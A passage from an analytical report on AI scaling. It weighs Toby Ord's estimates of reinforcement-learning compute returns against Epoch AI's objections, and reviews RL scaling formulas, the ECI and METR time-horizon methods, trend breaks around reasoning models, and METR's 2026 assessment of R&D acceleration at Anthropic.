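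A company may still find it worthwhile to scale RL further once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Let P be the compute for pretraining, and I the compute the model uses to answer questions over its whole life. Raising RL compute from P to 10P takes an extra 9P. By Ord's estimate, getting the same gain from longer thinking takes 3.2 times as much compute per answer, or an extra 2.2 × I. Scaling RL therefore takes less compute if I is more than about 4P, so a model that uses 10P to answer questions would easily justify it. For the next tenfold increase in RL, the threshold rises to about 41P. Heavy use of a model can therefore justify perhaps one tenfold increase beyond the point where RL and pretraining use equal compute, as long as Ord's estimate holds and the company has enough chips.

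Ord also suggests how a company should divide its compute among pretraining, inference and RL. If the gain from each is proportional to the logarithm of its compute, the best shares are proportional to the gain from a tenfold increase. By his figures, a GPT-sized step takes two tenfold increases in pretraining compute, three in inference compute or six in RL compute. One tenfold increase therefore gives a half, a third or a sixth of a step, so the best shares are 3 for pretraining, 2 for inference and 1 for RL. Ord gives this ratio in Tremlett and Ord's thread, and he expects pretraining's share to decline as high-quality text runs out. At this ratio, RL would get a third as much compute as pretraining, which might explain why companies had not rushed to make the two equal.

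The weights also fit Ord's broader forecast. If pretraining stopped contributing altogether, a tenfold increase in everything else would give half the gain it used to. In the same thread, Ord guesses that compute scaling will contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, though he doesn't derive the figure this way and doesn't expect companies to stop pretraining.

### Epoch's objections

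Epoch AI replied to him in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which accepts much of his argument. For tasks that a model can already solve if it thinks long enough, more thinking is often more cost-effective than more RL. RL also lets models solve tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before, but largely by helping them make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time they are generated.

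Epoch objects that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The charts have unnumbered axes and only a few points, and slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch points to an RL method that improved more than twice as steeply with compute as the one DeepSeek had used, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a tiny part of the budget, so Epoch thinks it likely that RL has become more efficient since. Much of the work since o1 and o3 has also gone into applying RL to fields beyond mathematics and coding, which a chart of AIME scores would not show.

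There is a more specific reason to think the slope could change. Ord links RL's poor returns to how little information it provides, since a long attempt earns only one right-or-wrong verdict and so gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much to learn from per operation as pretraining does. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the RL line sideways on a logarithmic axis, and the line would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

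R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, each step uses more compute than the last, and total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times the compute then gives only ten times the steps, which alone would halve the slope.

A developer could respond by cutting answers short. The recipe of Khatri and colleagues does this by stopping the model after about 12,000 thinking tokens and making it answer. But when they raised the limit on a whole response from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first and ended up better. Shorter answers reduce the compute RL needs but also limit what it can achieve, so part of the poor slope may come from developers choosing to save compute.

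Ord's comments that month in his discussion thread with Tremlett, which were not a reply to Epoch, are more moderate than his essay, which ended by suggesting that the industry may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. In the thread he expects only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He sees room for a tenfold increase before RL matches pretraining and another tenfold after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a training run ten times larger. He says he is only pointing out the limits of the current ways of using compute, and that a new one might take over when they run out, as happened with computer chips.

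### Formulas for RL

Ord and Epoch were arguing about a slope read off a company's marketing charts. By then, researchers at Meta and several universities had begun publishing their own experiments. They trained models with increasing amounts of RL and fitted formulas to the results, as Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams had done for pretraining.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for this, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Their formula for the share of problems the model solves after an amount of RL compute C is

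R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

Other researchers use a straight line on the same axis:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref),

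where b is the gain per step on the logarithmic scale, and C_ref is the amount of compute at which the score equals R₀. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compare the two and cite Meta's April 2026 report on its model Muse Spark as an example of the straight-line form. This is also the shape that Microsoft AI reported for MAI-Thinking-1 and that Ord assumes in the middle of the range.

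The two formulas can agree closely for a long time and then differ a lot. In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1, and the straight line runs through the first three points of the curve.

| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 72.7% |

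The first three rows are not enough to tell which formula is right, even though they cover a hundredfold range, as wide as the one in OpenAI's o1 charts. The formulas' forecasts for the next tenfold increase are 3 points and 16 points. A past straight-line trend is therefore weak evidence about the next increase in RL compute. This applies both to Ord's 10,000-fold climb and to forecasts that are more hopeful about RL.

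Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, offer a third form, which resembles the pretraining laws. They define the loss L as the share of test problems the model gets wrong and fit

log L = E − k × log C,

where E and k depend on the size of the model. Every tenfold increase in compute then removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, and the curve has no ceiling short of a perfect score. They trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on over 50,000 mathematics problems. The value of k was larger for larger models, so a bigger model got more from the same RL compute, but it rose little beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets the 32-billion model even beat the 72-billion one, because the smaller model could take more training steps for the same compute.

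### How far anyone has tested them

A formula for RL is useful to a company if it can predict the result of an expensive run from a cheaper one. Khatri and colleagues tested this by fitting their curve to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fit up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. For Scout, a larger model in Meta's Llama 4 family, the fit up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 45,000. Tan and colleagues tested their formula across model sizes. Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, they closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

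Both teams measured this on problems held out from the same collection as the training problems, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues also used other kinds of tests. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After step 200, predictions held up for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but were less reliable for coding and planning. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

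| Test of the formula | Fitted to | Extended to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | Close |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | Close |
| Tan and colleagues | Models up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Close |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 200 steps | 350 steps, nearly twice the compute | Close in mathematics, less so in coding and planning |

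None of these goes more than about three times beyond the compute used for the fit. OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 was a tenfold increase in compute, and Ord's argument covers four to six tenfold increases. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also show mathematically why such fits can mislead. In a simplified model of RL, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, and the possible error grows with the square of that range.

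The experiments support Epoch on one point, since the results depend heavily on the method. In Khatri's baseline recipe, computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula by which the model learns from its attempts also raised it considerably. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. Several popular adjustments changed how fast a model reached its ceiling but barely changed the ceiling. The slope that OpenAI measured in 2024 with its first large-scale method is therefore a poor guide to the slope of a 2026 method. Still, every recipe that ran long enough in these experiments was approaching some ceiling. Better methods postpone the flattening and perhaps raise the level at which it comes, but the experiments don't show that any method avoids it.

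How a developer divides the compute also matters. The total number of attempts in an RL run is the number of problems per step, times the attempts per problem, times the number of steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours varying these three and found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget, then levels off. On hard problems, extra attempts find rare successes that the model can learn from. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, going from DeepSeek's 16 attempts to 512 raises the chance of at least one success from under 2% to about 40%. In one set of their experiments, going from 512 attempts to as many as 2,048 gave no further improvement. They suggest that when the base model and the set of problems are fixed, the model eventually stops learning from extra compute.

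The supply of problems is therefore a separate limit, as Epoch had feared, though developers can loosen it by reusing problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and let the model see the same problems repeatedly. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit and did worse on new problems. A developer can thus stretch a set of problems tenfold or a little more, enough for about one scaling step the size of the one from o1 to o3.

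The base model also limits how far RL can go. In Khatri's experiments, the larger Scout model overtook the best result of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, and its ceiling was much higher. This agrees with DeepSeek's finding that RL works better on stronger base models. It also means that the gains from RL compute depend on pretraining, whereas Ord calculates the two separately, each with its own slope. A formula that covers both would need to include how the ceiling A changes as the base model improves, which Khatri and colleagues list as future work.

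### Whether RL adds ability or saves attempts

The disagreement between Ord and Epoch depends partly on whether RL lets a model do things that it could not do by thinking longer or trying more often. If RL only saves on inference, comparing RL and inference by cost is fair, but if it adds new abilities, that comparison leaves out its main benefit.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this by letting models try each problem 1,024 times and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that RL raised the score for a single attempt but lowered the score for 1,024 attempts. The trained model was more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve, but it no longer solved a few that the base model had solved only rarely. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, where the base model almost never succeeded, RL training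 on mathematics problems raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score for 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

A comparison of the base and RL-trained versions of one Qwen model on 240 questions found that RL had narrowed the range of strategies, from an average of 3.2 per question to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the base model might have used it if given more attempts. So RL seems mainly to make good strategies more frequent, which reduces the number of attempts needed. Where the base model very rarely succeeds, this can make a practically impossible task possible. These are small models with short training runs, and none of them did the long software tasks for which Epoch thinks RL matters most.

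RL also mainly improves the skills it trains. Tan and colleagues found steady gains on mathematics tests outside the training set, but hardly any on coding and science, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the same mathematics training moved the scores of a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tests. A company that wants broad improvement therefore has to apply RL to each field separately, and if it spreads a tenfold increase in RL compute over ten fields, each field gets less than a tenfold increase.

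### The price of the best answer and the price of the same answer

If RL compute becomes expensive to increase, more of the progress has to come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every answer. OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 was an early and extreme example. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and later thought that $30,000 might be closer.

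Using 172 times as much compute raised o3's score by 12 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. In the middle of the range, Ord finds a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase on the AIME and similar behaviour on ARC-AGI-1. He regards this straight-line trend as the middle of an S-shaped curve, and o3's result shows how little extra thinking can raise scores near the top.

Epoch AI's other objection to Ord is that frontier prices fall over time. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, find ways to run the same model with less computing, and teach models to reason in fewer words, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Chips also get cheaper. Epoch gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about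 5 million in December 2025. Because each token had become a little more than three times as expensive, the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level generally falls 5 to 10 times a year.

At the fast end of that range, a task that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch cautions that models below some size may never have strong general abilities, however well they imitate larger ones. It adds that models trained by imitation are more brittle and do particularly well on benchmarks, so the price of a given score may fall faster than the price of the useful work it is supposed to represent.

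Ord's estimate and Epoch's can both be right, because Ord estimates what a new level of ability costs when it first arrives, and Epoch estimates how quickly that cost falls afterwards. If a GPT-sized step from longer thinking alone takes 1,000 times as much test-time compute, and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the new level would cost what the old one did after roughly three to just over four years. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3, so on these figures longer thinking alone would still deliver affordable steps, but somewhat more slowly than pretraining used to. The calculation relies on the weakest part of each estimate, since nobody has measured a thousandfold increase in thinking on one test, and Epoch's rate comes mostly from benchmarks over a short period.

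In his thread with Tremlett, Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, kept rising partly because developers spend more on each attempt. He argues that costs will grow too fast, and a measure that ignores cost might hardly reflect this.

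## 2025 and 2026: whether one line fits the record before and after reasoning models

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend one of two charts, Epoch AI's index of test scores (the ECI) or METR's time horizons. Both have climbed faster since 2024 than before. In April 2026, Epoch published a test of whether one straight line could still describe the record. On three of its four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later models better than a single line did. How much that result proves depends partly on how Epoch and METR turn test results into points on a chart.

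### How the ECI puts old and new models on one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because tests that distinguished the models of 2023 are now too easy, and a test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given GPT-4 a score near zero. The ECI connects the two kinds of test through models that have scores on both.

Epoch AI spells out the method for a similar index that it built from mathematics questions. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Then

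probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The natural logarithm of the odds of success is a × (θ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the slope. An algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The ECI applies the same kind of formula to a model's overall score on each benchmark.

In this invented example, the slope is 1 on both tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
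|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 73% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

The middle model's log odds are +1 on the easy test and −1 on the hard one, so the hard test is 2 units more difficult. The old model's ability equals the easy test's difficulty, and the new model's ability equals the hard test's, so the new model is 2 units above the old one even though they never took the same test. The formula predicts the new model would score 88% on the easy test.

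Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If the ECI rises in a straight line, the odds of success on any given test multiply by the same factor every year.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Reasoning models fit that assumption less well, because RL raised DeepSeek's scores far more in mathematics than in factual knowledge. If the models that link old tests to new ones took mostly mathematics and coding tests, the index will show a gain partly specific to those subjects as a general one. Every new result can also shift old scores slightly. Epoch AI scored o1 at 142.3 in an analysis of data up to December 2025 and at 142.7 in an analysis of data from September 2026.

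### How METR builds a time horizon

METR avoids an abstract scale by measuring tasks in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks which a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. People with the relevant expertise do each task, and METR records how long they take.
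2. An AI model, with software that lets it use a computer, attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task, with length on a logarithmic scale.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It then completes two-thirds of 30-minute tasks, half of 60-minute tasks and a third of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, because 80% success means odds of four to one, which requires halving the task length twice. These lengths are the time a person would need, and the model may finish a 60-minute task in five minutes.

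The method works because the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether a model will complete it. METR found that the models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, and rarely completed those that take more than about four hours. Most of the tasks involve software.

A constant doubling time gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The individual points are uncertain, especially for strong models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The two ends differ by a factor of 11, or three and a half doublings, which is about ten months of progress at the fastest pace METR has published.

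### Eight curves on four measures

A line with a bend in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom. Epoch AI therefore judged its curves on later data, using four measures:

- **The ECI**, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- **METR's 50% time horizon**, as a logarithm.
- **A mathematics index** built from the MATH, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME tests and results collected by MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions.
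- **An index from WeirdML V2**, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets.

On each measure it fitted eight curves, where t is the time in years and the other letters are fitted numbers.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Two lines by model type | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | The level, the slope or both may change |
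| Line with a possible break | One line, or two with one breakpoint | The slope changes at a date the data choose |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by p, which is above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in proportion to size |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

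METR's series is already a logarithm, so an exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the average error of its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch had chosen six months as the main test in advance, but it also calculated the error for the next point only and for windows of three, nine and twelve months.

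A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways: only models that set a record on release; only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and that daily series with the steps between records smoothed out. The main conclusions were the same each time. To see how much the ranking of curves depended on a few points, Epoch dropped single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

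Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, which is why Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The test is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than of how it did. A line that jumps once and a curve that keeps bending upward can predict the next six months about equally well but differ enormously over five years.

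Epoch also split models into two types only after the shift, much as Kurzweil chose his measure of computing progress after he knew the outcome. Testing on later data only partly solves this problem.

Epoch doesn't claim that long chains of thought alone caused the speed-up. Companies also increased RL and test-time compute within the same few months, so a trend line can't separate the effects.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, and Epoch found no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent RL has not concentrated on these conditions, which Epoch offers as one possible reason for the result. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a real break. The other three measures did show acceleration, but WeirdML is the least like the tasks companies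 train on.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to RL. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work whose results are harder to check. The four measures are also not independent, because the ECI includes mathematics and coding tests.

### The published breaks side by side

Epoch and METR have each published figures for the change of pace, and they differ in size and date.

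| Series | Before | After | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, two joined lines | 8 points a year (6 to 11) | 15 points a year (13 to 18) | April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) |
| ECI, separate lines by model type | 6 points a year, non-reasoning | 14 points a year, reasoning | First reasoning models, September 2024 |
| METR's horizons, two joined lines fitted by Epoch | | 40% faster | October 2024 |
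| METR's own doubling times | 196 days, all models since 2019 | 89 days, models since 2024 | Start of 2024, chosen by METR |

Epoch AI got the April 2024 date by testing 5,000 possible breakpoints on the 17 models that had held the record since December 2021. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the results from resampling the data. Two standard scores that penalise extra parameters both favoured the bend over a single line, by about 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the record, one score favoured the bend in 90% of cases and the other in about 80%. This is moderately strong evidence for a break, but the analysis did not compare the bend with a smoothly accelerating curve.

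Much of the difference between rows comes from how they group the models. A break in April 2024 puts GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the fast period. Epoch AI instead sorted models by type, using data from September 2026, and put those two on the slow line with every other model up to GPT-4.5 that did not use long reasoning.

METR's own figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which also gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The slow figure of 196 days includes the recent models, so it understates the change in pace. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* announced a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This would raise the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93. At 89 days per doubling, the models of 2024 and 2025 span nearly eight doublings, and lowering the last model's horizon by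 20% removes about a third of a doubling.

The individual horizons that Epoch AI reproduces, which come from METR's older set of tasks, help explain why the same series gives 40% in one row and more than double in another.

| From | To | Horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, November 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.04 to 5.4 minutes | 5.7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 5.4 to 30 minutes | 7.8 months |
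| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 30 to 289 minutes | 4.0 months |

The pace after October 2024 is about 1.4 times the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but almost twice the pace of the 19 months just before. Progress in 2023 and early 2024 was unusually slow, so comparing reasoning models only with that period makes the speedup look larger. Each pace is calculated from just two models, though, and GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds is little better than a guess. If its horizon were eight seconds, the top of its interval, the doubling time in the first row would be 7.5 months and the 19-month stretch would no longer look slow.

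### One example from Epoch's table

The separate lines for the two model types look cleaner than the scores behind them. Epoch AI lists every score with a 90% interval, and these are the ones that matter most for the comparison:

| Model | Release | Type | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
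| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | Non-reasoning | 135.2 | 124.3 to 136.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |

The top score among non-reasoning models rose 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus and 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The average is a little under 6 points a year, the slope Epoch reports, but neither year's gain was close to that. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus overlap almost completely, so the true change between them could have been several points in either direction. A second version of GPT-4, from June 2023, scored 121.9, more than four points below the first. GPT-4.5's interval lies wholly above GPT-4's, so the gain over the two years is real.

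In December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, then the best non-reasoning model, and their intervals don't overlap. The non-reasoning line takes more than a year to rise 7.5 points.

Epoch's slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, however, cover different periods. The reasoning line runs from September 2024 to June 2026, while the non-reasoning line stops at GPT-4.5 because Epoch counts every later model as reasoning. The two types overlap for only five and a half months, during which the best non-reasoning score rose from 132.7 to 137.6, a rate of nearly 12 points a year. The slopes therefore differ much less during the overlap than across the whole record, though the gap in scores is large throughout.

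Pairs of related models show that gap more clearly. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher. Alibaba released ordinary and thinking versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the thinking version scored 5.7 points higher. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 that month and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, and the thinking model scored 5.5 points higher.

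Adding reasoning to a given model raised its score by about six points, which would explain a one-time jump but not a steeper slope. A steeper slope requires continued gains from RL, longer thinking or better base models. OpenAI's releases fit that pattern, with scores rising within eight months from 129.1 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 135.8 for o1-preview, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. If all four share a base model, which is plausible but unconfirmed for o3, nearly all of the gain came from work done after pretraining.

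### Whether the speed-up began before o1

The April 2024 break makes it hard to credit reasoning models with starting the acceleration. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, after even the latest date in Epoch's interval for the break, 19 August.

Part of the problem comes from how analysts usually fit a break. Epoch AI's joined-line analysis required the two lines to meet. Such a fit cannot include a sudden jump, so the steeper line must start early to reach the new level in time. When Epoch AI fitted the lines separately, the reasoning line was at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4, so the gap shrinks by 7.8 points a year going backwards, and the lines meet about seven months before that date.

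4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years

The trend lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A method that forces the lines to join would therefore tend to put the break in the first half of 2024, even if reasoning models had caused the whole speed-up. Allowing the level to jump at the break, as Epoch did in its April 2026 study, removes this effect.

The objection remains, because ordinary models sped up too. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, and less than eleven months later GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher. On METR's older tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking, reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. Anthropic may have already begun using RL on coding tasks that a program could check, without training the model to write long chains of thought. Cleaner training data and better fine-tuning could also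 have contributed. Anthropic hasn't published enough to determine the cause.

Then again, the fast year may have made up for a slow one. GPT-4 arrived well ahead of its rivals in March 2023, so a trend that starts there will look flat until others catch up. With Epoch's version of the index that includes older models, the trend can start a year earlier. The best score rose 7.2 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then 0.8 to Claude 3 Opus, then 10.6 to GPT-4.5, an average of 6.3 points a year over three years. On that reading, ordinary models followed one line throughout, in uneven steps. The score for GPT-3.5 has an interval of 18 points, so this is weak evidence for a steady line, but the evidence for an early break is no stronger.

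Epoch dates the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. This fits the arrival of reasoning models better, since horizons doubled no faster than their long-run average between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most likely, ordinary models began improving modestly faster during 2024, possibly just catching up, and then progress jumped and continued at a steeper rate when companies began to scale RL and thinking together. The exact month of the change depends on the method used.

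### The record up to the autumn of 2026

The faster pace on the ECI had not faded by September 2026, though some observers had expected it to once RL caught up with pretraining in compute. The record rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, or about 12.6 points a year, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Half a year is a short time over which to measure a rate. The "Pro" models also use more compute per question than ordinary versions, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above GPT-5.5.

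Epoch AI had fitted the line only up to Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, provides a test of it. The fit predicted a score of 165.3 for that date, with a prediction interval from 162 to 171. Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which was two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The prediction was accurate, though it extended only three months beyond the last fitted point.

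Lee also splits the index by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress on Epoch's line. The overall frontier can stay on a straight line even if the models that set it move ahead in different subjects.

METR's series has also continued upward. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the update. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that were more open-ended. It found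 that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The previous chart had shown a doubling about every four months.

Models did much worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to Epoch's warning that the speed-up may be narrower than the headline numbers. They don't show whether models' judgment is improving slowly, because measuring a rate of improvement requires scores from more than one date.

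The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does inside those companies. He finds that the tasks there are much shorter, and that the length of real tasks at OpenAI, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from extending METR's chart.

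That is a fair criticism of using the charts to forecast real work, but it is weaker evidence against the trend itself, because it covers only a few months and the mix of tasks may have changed. Employees tend to give a better model harder jobs, which lowers its success rate on work of a given length. Naam had little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released comparable figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

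Anthropic gave METR access to some of the data that outsiders lack. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

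METR's central judgment, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The baseline period starts at about the time of Epoch's break in the ECI, so METR is describing a second speed-up on top of the one in 2024.

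The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The company's scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Much of the argument depends on unreleased models. METR learned of three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi concedes that with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's figures at the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 supported that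 view, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend and Opus 4.7 only one point above it. A single step is a poor explanation once the internal models are included.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In Epoch's public scores, the speed-up depends on the end date. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it rose 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. Measuring to Fable 5.1 in September 2026 instead lowers the later rate to about 18 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier one.

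Anthropic also started behind the frontier. Sonnet 4.5 was three points below the record at release, and Fable 5 set a new one. A company that is catching up can speed up for a year while the frontier keeps its old pace, as it roughly had on Epoch's line up to September.

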